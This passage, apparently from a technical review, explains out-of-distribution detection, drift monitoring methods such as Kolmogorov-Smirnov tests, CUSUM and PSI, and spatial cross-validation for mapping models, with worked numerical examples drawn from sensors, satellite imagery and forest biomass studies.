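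The geophysical signals had mixed effects. Leaving them out raised the AUROC for predicting bad burn-scar maps from 0.79 to 0.84, probably because a small tree with few training examples can pick up chance patterns in them. For floods, however, the tree used the number of nearby pretraining images in all 30 training runs. In a conference abstract on the same system, Cohrs, Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues (2026) add that failures cluster in particular regions and climates, which would help developers decide where to collect more images. But the tree learns only from failures in its own training data, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

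*RS-OOD* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for users with few labelled images. It starts from a model trained on satellite images and text, and compares each image with two descriptions, one of the whole scene and one of its details. If the two comparisons disagree, the detector treats the image as suspect. The system also adds its own confident answers to the training data, so a confident mistake can become a training label, as with the electronic nose. Wang and colleagues state that RS-OOD consistently beats existing methods, but the paper's only table of results scores methods for outlining small objects, so it does not support that claim.

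### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the problem, because a classifier can learn to tell familiar classes apart without learning what distinguishes them from everything else. Distances between embeddings measure whether the classifier's internal numbers are unusual, and confidence measures how strongly it favors one class over the others. Neither is the probability that the image comes from a different distribution.

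A classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks told them apart with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their embeddings almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because nothing in training had required the classifier to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.54.

Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, with the correct labels, to find out how much of the failure is unavoidable. Ordinary detectors never have these labels, so they treat this "oracle" as an upper limit on detection performance. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test. Ordinary detectors did worse, largely because they weighted the wrong directions in the embedding. Choosing the best directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by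 over 10 points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar photographs made detection worse on others.

Classifiers are unsure about familiar photographs that show several objects, and confidence scores separated these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

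Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images improved detection in most tests, but cost over 10% in accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance.
- Adding an "anything else" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters.
- Disagreement within an ensemble shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs don't become any rarer.

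Models that estimate how common each input is among familiar ones don't escape the objection. Suppose familiar sensor readings follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of 2 and −2 are equally rare among the familiar ones, so such a model gives them the same score. The right comparison is the ratio

(probability among unfamiliar readings) / (probability among familiar readings) = exp(2x − 2)

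This ratio is 7.4 at x = 2 but 0.0025 at x = −2, so the first reading is probably unfamiliar and the second almost certainly isn't. But computing the ratio requires knowing what unfamiliar readings look like.

Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that it is principled to use such a ratio, with a stand-in for the unknown distribution. TARDIS fits this idea because its final classifier compares training images with new ones from the places where the model will be used. This answers part of the objection, but TARDIS still depends on what the original model's activations contain.

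Another possible reply is that the tests are at fault. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found that a detector had an AUROC of 0.33 on scanned documents, worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on memos and the detector's set of familiar examples included them, so the detector was correct to rate them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.91.

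This reply doesn't show that detectors work in general. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets for signs of the same mistake, and the check flagged only one pair, which is hard to tell apart anyway. In 19 clean set-ups, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. The highway images in the TARDIS tests also support this conclusion, because the best layer separated them well once the labels were known.

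Map users need to find errors, and a score can do that without measuring unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues argue that ensemble disagreement is a poor measure of unfamiliarity, yet using it cut the share of bad burn-scar maps by more than half in SHRUG-FM's test. It can't help when all the models make the same confident mistake, which is most likely with a class that none of them has learned. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a model should cope with a change or flag it. A flood model should cope with haze, so its developer would do better to train it on hazy images than to flag them. It can't cope with mudflows if it can only output water or dry land. Its developer could train a detector on images of mudflows, but that detector might still miss a lava flow.

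## Detecting change in a stream of inputs

Some changes, such as a river gauge slipping down its post, are easier to detect across many inputs than in one, as Almansour and Tonguz found with batches of photographs. Monitoring software therefore compares groups of recent inputs with a reference set from a period when the model worked well.

### Comparing a window with a reference set

The latest n inputs form a window, which moves forward as new inputs arrive. The software measures how much the window differs from the reference set and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The operator usually sets the threshold so that 5% of tests would raise an alarm by chance alone.

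For a single measurement such as river depth, a common measure is the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic*. If F(x) is the share of reference readings at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for the window, then

D = the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)| over all x

Suppose depths follow a bell curve with an average of 200 centimetres and a standard deviation of 50. Normally 58% of readings are at or below 210 centimetres. After the gauge slips by 20 centimetres, only 42% are, so D is 0.16.

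*Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation* (Lanzante, 2021) gives the formulas for the threshold. If the readings are independent and the reference set is much larger than the window, the threshold is about 1.36/√n. Just after a change, most of the window is still old readings, which dilute the difference. This table shows roughly how many new readings must arrive before D crosses the threshold, ignoring random variation.

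| Window | Threshold for D | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of 0.4 (the slipped gauge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 25 | Never |
| 100 | 0.14 | 36 | 86 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 50 | 121 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 71 | 172 |

A longer window can detect smaller shifts, but it takes longer to detect large ones.

An image's embedding may contain hundreds of numbers. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares them all at once, using a function that gives two inputs a similarity of 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

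MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the window has the same distribution as the reference set, the three averages are about equal and the result is near 0. If the averages are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.4. The operator has to choose the distance at which similarity fades. If this distance is too long, all inputs look alike, and if it is too short, no two do.

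Testing each measurement separately can miss a change in how the measurements relate to each other. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), researchers gradually weakened the link between two variables in simulated data. A classifier's precision fell substantially, yet the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test never detected the change. However, a measure that covers many kinds of change is less sensitive to any particular one, according to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026).

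### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM) needs no fixed window. Take a vibration sensor on a pump whose readings normally average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The detector converts each reading x into y = (x − 50) / 5 and updates a running sum:

C = max(0, previous C + y − k)

It raises an alarm when C exceeds h. A second sum, with −y in place of y, detects falling readings. The usual settings are k = 0.5, which is half the shift the operator wants to detect, and h = 5. In this made-up example, the sensor's average has just risen by one standard deviation, to 55.

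| Reading since the change | Value | y − 0.5 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 52 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 61 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 49 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 57 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 58 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 50 | −0.5 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 59 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 56 | 0.7 | 5.4 (alarm) |

None of these readings is suspicious by itself, since even 61 is only 2.2 standard deviations above the old average. But y − 0.5 now averages +0.5, so C takes about ten readings to reach 5. Before the change, y − 0.5 averaged −0.5, which kept C near zero.

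The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* and the tables of the software company SAS agree on the exact averages. The detector catches this shift after 10.38 readings and gives a false alarm every 465.44 readings. A standard approximation confirms both. If s is the average of y − k, and b = h + 1.166, then

average number of readings before an alarm ≈ (exp(−2sb) + 2sb − 1) / (2s²)

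For s = 0.5 this gives 10.3. For s = −0.5 it gives 938, and running two sums halves that to 469.

A simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations from the average, needs about 44 readings to catch the same shift and gives more false alarms. CUSUM is still slow for very small shifts, taking 139 readings to catch a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

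At one false alarm per 465 readings, a gauge that reports every ten minutes would produce one about every three days. Raising h to 6 lengthens the interval to nine days and delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two readings.

### Why correlated readings break these figures

All these figures assume that each reading is independent of the one before. River depths are not independent, because a river that is high now will almost certainly still be high in ten minutes. A wet week therefore adds one positive deviation after another to C, and the detector raises an alarm even though the gauge is working properly.

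Lanzante gives a common rule of thumb for how much information correlated readings contain. If r is the correlation between each reading and the next, n readings are worth about

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. At r = 0.9, a day's 144 readings are worth about 8. When Lanzante applied the ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to simulated data with correlations like those of daily temperatures, it gave false positives in roughly 30 to 50% of comparisons instead of 5%. Putting the smaller number into the test's formula removed the false positives, but the test then missed some real differences.

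For CUSUM, a correlation of 0.6 doubles the standard deviation of a sum over many readings. According to the SAS tables, independent readings that varied twice as much as the operator assumed would cause a false alarm every 14 readings. Correlated readings also move more slowly, so the exact figure would differ, but false alarms would be far more frequent than once every 465 readings.

One remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and monitor the prediction errors, which are close to independent if the predictions are good. However, faults are harder to see in these errors. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of any deviation will carry over to the next reading. If a fault raises every reading by 10, the first prediction error rises by 10, but the next rises by only 1 because the model has already predicted the other 9. Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of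 Control Charting Methods for Autocorrelated Data*, simulated this with false alarms fixed at one in 500 readings. Their best detector of a standard type took 5 readings to catch a sudden shift in independent data, and 130 to catch one of the same size when the correlation was 0.9.

### False alarms from constant testing

A monitor that tests many inputs every day has many chances to be wrong. If a model has 14 independent inputs and the software tests each one daily at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

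1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

so about half of all days bring one. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each input then has a threshold of 0.05 / 14, or 0.36%, and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 5% a day, which is still one every three weeks.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census records with 14 inputs. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The clear result concerns the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring. It sorts values into bins and compares the share p of reference values in each bin with the share q of new ones:

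PSI = sum over bins of (q − p) × log(q / p)

At the usual threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12.2 days with batches of 150, and on 1.6 days with batches of 200. Small batches do badly because sampling noise raises their PSI. With ten bins and a large reference set, PSI averages about 9/n for a batch of n records even when nothing has changed, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50, just below the threshold, and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

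Singh's conclusions about the Bonferroni correction are unreliable. The paper gives the corrected threshold as about 0.007, twice the true value. It also states that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its tables show the same number with and without it for every detector and batch size. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised false alarms on at most 0.4 days out of 30, whereas testing 14 independent inputs without a correction would raise them on about 15. Perhaps the software already applied a correction in both versions.

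The experiment also included real shifts. When Singh gradually raised everyone's age by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change on 90% of the affected days, while MMD with its default settings never detected it. Real sensor streams would probably cause more false alarms than these shuffled records, which have no seasonal patterns or day-to-day correlation.

### Tests that bound false alarms for good

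Some newer tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long they run. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes one of a family of methods that treat monitoring as betting. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each new reading at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed.

For example, a monitor could start with 1 unit of money and stake 20% of what it has on each reading being above the reference median. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If nothing has changed, wins and losses are equally likely, and an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever going off. If a change puts 80% of readings above the median, the money typically grows by 11% per reading and reaches 20 units after about 30 readings.

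The guarantee can delay detection because this simple bet typically loses 2% per reading during quiet periods. After 465 quiet readings, the monitor would need about 120 more to catch the same change. The method in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* instead controls the average time to a false alarm, as CUSUM does, and lets the monitor revise its bets as data arrive. On three real datasets, monitors that revised their bets detected shifts faster than those with fixed bets.

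Neither kind of guarantee is reliable if the assumption behind it is wrong. In the example, the odds are fair only if each reading has an even chance of being above the median, whatever the earlier readings were. In a wet week, one high river reading is likely to follow another, so the assumption fails even though the gauge is working correctly.

### Alarms that only report the season

Seasons cause the most predictable of these alarms. Suppose a thermometer's readings average 20 °C in July and 0 °C in January, with a standard deviation of 4 °C within each month. January's average is five standard deviations below July's, so any of these detectors that uses July as its baseline will raise an alarm every winter.

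A reference set that covers the whole year stops those alarms but hides real faults. A thermometer that reads 8 °C too high in January reports about 8 °C, which is ordinary for the year. Compared only with earlier Januaries, that reading is two standard deviations too warm. Lanzante tests New York's temperatures this way, comparing Januaries with Januaries and Julys with Julys. This leaves much less reference data for each month. Adding every new reading to the reference set isn't a safe way to get more, because a slowly ageing sensor's errors would gradually come to count as normal.

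A winter alarm doesn't matter if the flood model has passed tests in every season. For the Finnish flood model, which was tested only on summer images, the same alarm would have been a useful warning about snow.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

A monitor that receives only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, however much data it collects. Suppose wheat and barley look exactly alike in satellite images, and a crop-mapping model labels both as wheat. If farmers all switch from wheat to barley, the images stay the same, so the monitor cannot detect that the model's labels are now wrong.

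1. The images have the same distribution in both worlds.
2. A monitor is a rule that turns a series of images into "alarm" or "no alarm".
3. Every series of images is equally likely in both worlds, so an alarm is equally likely too.
4. If the monitor raises a false alarm in world A 5% of the time, it catches the change in world B only 5% of the time.

The model is right about all of these fields in world A and wrong about all of them in world B. Monitoring its confidence, its embeddings or the disagreement within an ensemble doesn't help, because the software computes all of these from the images. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument. In its simulations of pure concept shift in two domains, none of the label-free measures changed at all.

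Even when the inputs change, they may not show how much harm the change has done. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating accuracy from unlabelled data is impossible without an assumption about the kind of shift. Suppose the flood detector from the worked example of label shift simply flags dark scenes, and the number it flags falls from 500 to 140 per 1,000. The cause could be a label shift, in which floods have become rare but look the same, or a covariate shift, in which dark scenes have become rarer but are just as likely to be floods.

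| Out of 1,000 new scenes | If it is label shift | If it is covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 140 | 140 |
| Correct alarms | 45 | 126 |
| Missed floods | 5 | 86 |

The images are equally consistent with label shift and covariate shift. Under label shift most alarms are false, while under covariate shift the detector misses 86 floods, so the right response depends on which shift occurred.

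### Late labels and small samples of labels

A visit to the wheat field would answer the question immediately. Labels that arrive late are still useful because the operator can compare them with the model's old outputs, but they show how the model performed weeks or months ago. The operator also has to set alarm thresholds carefully. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested thresholds set on shuffled data by applying them to real streams in their natural order, and the false-alarm rate was 68 to 99%. Thresholds set on data in its natural order removed the false alarms but caught almost none of the deliberately introduced errors.

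*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can be used if someone can check a few inputs at each step. A second model, or the monitored model itself, predicts labels for a large unlabelled batch, and the checked inputs are used to correct for errors in those predictions. For example, suppose the predicted labels imply that the monitored model is wrong on 8% of 10,000 images. On 100 images that a person has checked, the predicted labels imply an error rate of 7%, but the true rate is 12%. The corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 7) = 13%.

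The guesses don't have to be good, but poor ones make the estimate less precise. The method also bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The checked inputs must be a random sample of what the model currently receives, which is hard to arrange if inspectors visit only fields near a road.

Zhang and colleagues raise an alarm when the average error since monitoring began is too high, so the alarm can come long after the error rises. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 300 days and 40% after that, and the operator tolerates an average of 15%. Even if the operator knows the error rate exactly, the average takes another 60 days to pass 15%.

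### Second sensors and the laws of physics

A second sensor can largely replace labels for detecting faults in an instrument. Florida State University's *Hypothesis Testing*, a set of lecture slides, compares daily maximum temperatures in two neighbouring cities over one January. The standard deviation was nearly 8 °F in each city, and the correlation between one day's temperature and the next day's was 0.52 in one city and 0.61 in the other. The difference between the cities had a standard deviation of only 2.28 °F and almost no correlation from day to day (0.08), because the same weather affected both.

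If a thermometer starts reading 2.28 °F too high, the shift is less than a third of the standard deviation of its own readings, but a full standard deviation of the difference between its readings and a second thermometer's. CUSUM would catch the shift in about 10 days using the difference. Using the one thermometer alone, it would take well over a month and raise many more false alarms because successive readings are correlated.

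The difference between two thermometers' readings doesn't show which one is wrong, so the operator needs a third thermometer or a site visit. Comparing the readings also misses faults that affect both sensors equally, such as a firmware update that shifts every reading by the same amount. GPS interference can likewise make every receiver on a ship report the wrong position.

Physical laws give another check. If 120 cubic metres of water per second pass an upstream gauge and 30 join from a tributary, a downstream gauge should soon measure about 150. If it reads 110 and nobody is diverting water, at least one instrument is wrong. For satellite images, a patch of desert whose brightness hardly changes can serve as a reference. The Sentinel-2 offset of January 2022 would have raised its apparent reflectance by 0.1 in every band overnight. But none of these checks would reveal the switch from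 wheat to barley, since every instrument would be working correctly.

### Whether the change does any harm

A detector can raise an alarm about changed inputs even when the outputs are no worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a model for tabular data under several real shifts and found that some hardly affected it. The model's accuracy in predicting income even rose by 9.5 points when the inputs changed from census records of men to those of women.

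A radio experiment showed that input alarms can be a poor guide to harm. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) counted a change as harmful if it raised the model's mean squared error by at least 50%, and as benign if it raised the error by at most 20%. The table shows how often three monitors raised an alarm.

| What the monitor tracks | Harmful changes | Benign changes |
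|---|---|---|
| The inputs | 38% | 31% |
| The model's internal activations | 58% | 34% |
| The model's error on held-out data | 82% | 9% |

Averaging over five windows raised the error monitor's detection rate to 96%, with 8% false alarms. It made the other two worse, because their alarm rates for harmless changes rose to between 50 and 60%. The error monitor has the advantage of comparing the model's output with held-out measurements, which most map-makers cannot do.

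Without such measurements, a developer can reproduce the change on old data whose labels are known. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because software has failed to match listeners to their records, which doesn't. A common estimator that assumes a real change in behaviour gave an F1 score for the model that was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the records were faulty. An estimator that assumes faulty records was off by 0.41 and 0.05 respectively.

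Leest and colleagues therefore use processing logs to identify faults, copy those faults into the old data, and reweight the old customers to resemble the current ones. In one week of their test case, customer profiles were missing for a large share of the records, but restoring them would have helped little. Correcting a mislabelled payment type mattered more. The same approach would have worked for Sentinel-2. A developer could have added 1,000 to every stored value in some old labelled images and measured how much worse the crop map became, without waiting for new labels.

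A replay includes only the changes the developer has noticed. In the eighth week of the test case, the share of customers leaving nearly doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply. The replay did not show the drop, and the researchers could not establish its cause. Labels for that week would have arrived 37 days later.

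## How the choice of test locations changes the measured accuracy

Before releasing a model, a developer has to estimate its accuracy from the labelled places available. When the model produces a map, these places are often close together, because people collect data in places that are easy to reach. Choosing different places to hold back for testing can change the score from good to poor, even though the map stays the same.

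### Why neighbours make an easy test

Developers usually measure accuracy by cross-validation. In its common form, the developer divides the labelled points at random into ten groups, called folds. The developer trains a model on nine folds and tests it on the tenth, repeating this until each fold has been the test set once. The final model is usually trained on all the points.

Random folds give misleadingly high accuracy when the points are clustered. Suppose a survey team has measured 20 plots in each of 50 valleys. With ten random folds, a held-back plot still has about 17 plots from its own valley in the training set. A model can then score well by recognising the valley and giving its typical value, even if it has learned nothing that applies to the valleys the team never visited, which may make up most of the map. The electronic nose tests that gave overly high accuracy had the same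 fault, except that their training and test samples were close in time rather than in space.

### Forest biomass and nematodes

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on a model of forest biomass, the weight of the trees above ground, in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. Their data came from inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. They combined the plots into one-kilometre squares and trained a random forest on 36 predictors describing climate, terrain, soil and the light that the forest reflects to a satellite. The model's score, R², is the squared correlation between predicted and observed values, so unlike the soil-carbon score it can't fall below 0.

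| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 geographic clusters, each held back in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model, always answering the training average | – | 82 |

In the second test, the model was only 4.5 tonnes better than a constant.

The researchers then tested one square at a time, after removing all training squares within a certain distance of it. R² was 0.50 with no gap, about 0.15 with a gap of 50 kilometres, and almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. A second model, which received only each square's coordinates, did about as well at every distance. The researchers also reversed the task and predicted a square's position from its climate, terrain and satellite values, with a typical error of about 25 kilometres. These values apparently indicated roughly where a square was, and the first model based its prediction on the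 biomass of nearby squares.

That is useful for filling small gaps between measured squares but not for mapping a forest 200 kilometres away. Satellites might still be able to measure biomass, because the data used here were ten-year summaries without seasonal changes, and Ploton and colleagues accept that other ways of using the images might work better.

They also re-examined a global map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. Its developers had reported an R² of 0.86 from random folds, but a model that used only coordinates reached 0.80. Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023) also worked with data from published global maps in *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models*. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reports that their study found an R² for nematodes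 of 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones. The 0.46 comes from a separate analysis, so the gap between it and the original 0.86 doesn't measure the effect of test locations. For specific leaf area, a plant trait, the R² was 0.62 with random folds and 0.30 with spatial ones. Ludwig and colleagues concluded that they couldn't produce reliable global maps without leaving gaps.

### The case for distant test points

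Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, explain how a model can learn to recognise locations without anyone noticing. For example, if a lizard spread from one island to its neighbours, nearby islands will have similar lizard populations because of this history, and they will also have similar climates. A model will therefore use climate to predict lizards, even if climate doesn't affect them. If the test islands are chosen at random, the model will score well because their neighbours are in the training set, but it could fail completely in another archipelago.

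Roberts and colleagues recommend holding back whole blocks. In their simulations and case studies, blocks were almost always more appropriate than random folds for predicting new data or finding the predictors that really matter. Ploton and colleagues agree, and treat a test square within about 100 kilometres of a training square as a near-repeat of it because biomass is correlated over that distance.

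The 2017 paper also warns that its method can overstate the error a model makes when filling gaps between measured places. If the blocks follow a climate gradient, holding one back may remove every cold place from the training data. The model is then tested on the harder task of predicting for a climate it wasn't trained on. Ploton and colleagues partly guarded against this in their one-square tests by discarding squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data.

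### The case for a random sample of the map

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) make that weakness their main objection in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as the error over all the pixels in a fixed area. To estimate it, they recommend drawing a probability sample, in which every place has a known, nonzero chance of being picked, and finding the true value at each chosen place.

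When test locations are drawn at random from the whole map, some will be next to training points. They belong in the test because parts of the map are also next to training points. The resemblance between neighbours doesn't bias the estimate, since the random draw decides which places enter the test. A test that leaves out every place near a training point measures only the error in the parts of the map far from training points.

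Random folds and tests that leave a wide gap between training and test plots can give different error estimates that are both correct. Suppose a model's average error is 40 tonnes per hectare near the training plots and 80 far from them. If the plots are clustered, random folds test the model only near training plots and give an error of about 40, while a test with a wide gap gives about 80 because it covers only distant places.

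| Share of the map near training plots | True average error | Random folds | Distant test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 40 | 80 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 10% | 76 | 40 | 80 |

Wadoux and colleagues tested their argument on an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 squares for training, built a model, and compared each estimate of its error with the real error over the whole area. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. The probability sample gave unbiased estimates that varied little. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates when the training squares were spread across the area, but underestimated the error when the squares were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error with all three patterns, and the worst was the one that tests a single square after removing its neighbours.

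The size of the gap probably explains much of that pessimism. The researchers followed Ploton's rule and removed every training square within 350 kilometres of the test square. A circle of that radius covers about a quarter of the study area, so the model often had to predict much further from its training data than it would when making the map.

The main difficulty is obtaining a probability sample, since many ecological maps rely on databases that combine surveys made for other purposes, and visiting random points in a rainforest is expensive. Wadoux and colleagues accept ordinary cross-validation as a rough substitute, but warn that it is deficient for clustered data. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that several later studies have used the 2021 paper to justify random folds. That justification holds only if the study's own sample points are well spread.

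### A simulation with the opposite result

Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* that spatial methods generally estimated a model's error better than random folds did. They simulated 100 landscapes governed by the same rules, trained a model on each, and treated its error on the other 99 as the true error. The table gives averages over all the settings they tried.

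| Method | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| True error on other landscapes | 0.715 |
| Geographic clusters held back | 0.743 |
| Square blocks held back | 0.664 |
| Random folds | 0.440 |
| Single points held back, neighbours removed | 0.429 |

The last method greatly overestimated the error in the Amazon, but here it underestimated it as much as random folds did. Even with the best settings, the spatial methods' estimates fell within the normal range of true errors only about 60% of the time.

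The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Mahoney and colleagues wanted to know how well a model would perform in a landscape with no spatial connection to its training data, whereas Wadoux and colleagues asked about performance in the area the training data came from. The 2023 paper cautions that its results may not apply to map accuracy.

Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, mapped old-growth forest in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. They compared ordinary satellite measurements with embeddings from two geospatial foundation models, TESSERA and AlphaEarth. They scored each on the share of parcels flagged as old-growth that really were, summarised over all possible thresholds. Random guessing would score 0.21.

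When the researchers held back geographic blocks for testing, the TESSERA version scored 0.84 and led both other versions by 0.08. After they also removed training parcels within 10 kilometres of the test block, it scored 0.73, and its leads shrank to 0.03 and 0.04 and were no longer statistically significant. The loss of training data can't explain much of the drop, because removing half the parcels at random lowered the scores by less than 0.04. The study is too small to show that TESSERA's lead disappears, since the margins of error still include a lead as large as before.

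Ratsakatika and colleagues used the 10-kilometre gap when comparing the models, but not when choosing one to map the mountains themselves. The unlabelled parcels there lie among labelled ones, so the model can legitimately learn from neighbouring parcels.

### Matching the distances

Linnenbrink and colleagues measure how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point, then choose folds that put the test points at similar distances from their own nearest training points. The resulting folds are close to random if the training points cover the area evenly, and close to large blocks if the map extends far beyond them.

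The software sorts the training points into geographic clusters and merges these into folds in many different ways. It chooses the arrangement in which the distances from test points to their nearest training points best match the distances from places on the map to theirs. It measures the mismatch with the *Wasserstein distance*, which for two lists of equal length is the average gap between corresponding values after both lists are sorted. Suppose three places on the map are 20, 50 and 80 kilometres from the nearest training point. If random folds put the test points 2, 3 and 4 kilometres away, the gaps are 18, 47 and 76, and the mismatch is 47. If another arrangement puts them 25, 45 and 70 kilometres away, the mismatch is under 7, so the software chooses that arrangement over the random folds.

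Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, demonstrate the method on a map of plant species richness in South America, built from clustered training plots. R² was 0.71 with random folds and 0.47 with distance-matched folds. When they used the distance-matched folds to select five of the eleven predictors, R² on those folds rose to 0.52. Random folds gave 0.71 for both versions, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the simpler model. Part of the rise to 0.52 may be luck, because the researchers used the same folds to select the predictors and to measure the result.

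Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with 100 runs for each of four sampling patterns. The training points were spread at random, missing from some areas, strongly clustered, or all outside the region to be mapped. Distance-matched folds estimated the true error reliably in the first three cases. In the fourth, every form of cross-validation overestimated the accuracy, and only the probability sample still gave a reliable estimate.

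Cross-validation can only test a model under conditions that occur in its data. If all the training points lie within 200 kilometres of each other, no choice of folds can test how well the model predicts 500 kilometres away from them. A new region may also have a climate or terrain that none of the training points has. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend limiting both the map and its stated accuracy to places that the training data represent.

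### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma proposed a five-step method for finding a map's *area of applicability*, the part where the error measured in cross-validation should hold on average.

1. Scale the predictors. Subtract each predictor's training average and divide by its standard deviation, so that degrees and millimetres become comparable.
2. Weight them. Multiply each predictor by its importance to the model, for example how much the error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values.
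3. For each place on the map, find the training point with the most similar predictors. The distance between them is the square root of the summed squared differences. If a place is 2 standard deviations warmer and 1 wetter than a training point, and the weights are 1 and 0.5, the distance is √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06.
4. Divide the distance to this nearest point by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the *dissimilarity index*.
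5. Exclude every place whose index is above a threshold.

In Meyer and Pebesma's illustration, a place's nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. The place differs more from its closest match than training points differ from each other on average. An index of 0 would mean that the place's predictors exactly match those of a training point.

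To set the threshold, the developer also calculates an index for each training point, but uses the distance to the nearest point in a different cross-validation fold, because cross-validation tested the model's predictions at that distance. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these indices.

Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% cut-off after comparing six cut-offs in 972 simulations. They created 81 artificial variables that depended on Europe's climate and sampled each at 25, 50, 75 and 100 random places, three times at each sample size. With the 95% cut-off, the error inside the area agreed best with the cross-validation error, differing by only 0.002 on average, while errors outside were much larger. In one simulation, with true values from 0 to 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The threshold in that simulation was 0.59,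 and an index of 1.07 would be far above it.

The choice of folds affects this threshold as well as the score. Meyer and Pebesma repeated that simulation with ten training points clustered around each of the original 50 places.

| Folds | Measured error | True error inside the area | Area of applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.021 | 0.024 | Smaller |
| Whole clusters held back | 0.039 | 0.043 | Considerably larger |

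Each measured error is about right for the area its test represents. Random folds give the lower error, 0.021, but it applies only to places very similar to the training points. A developer who reports 0.021 for the entire map is using it where the other test's error is the better estimate.

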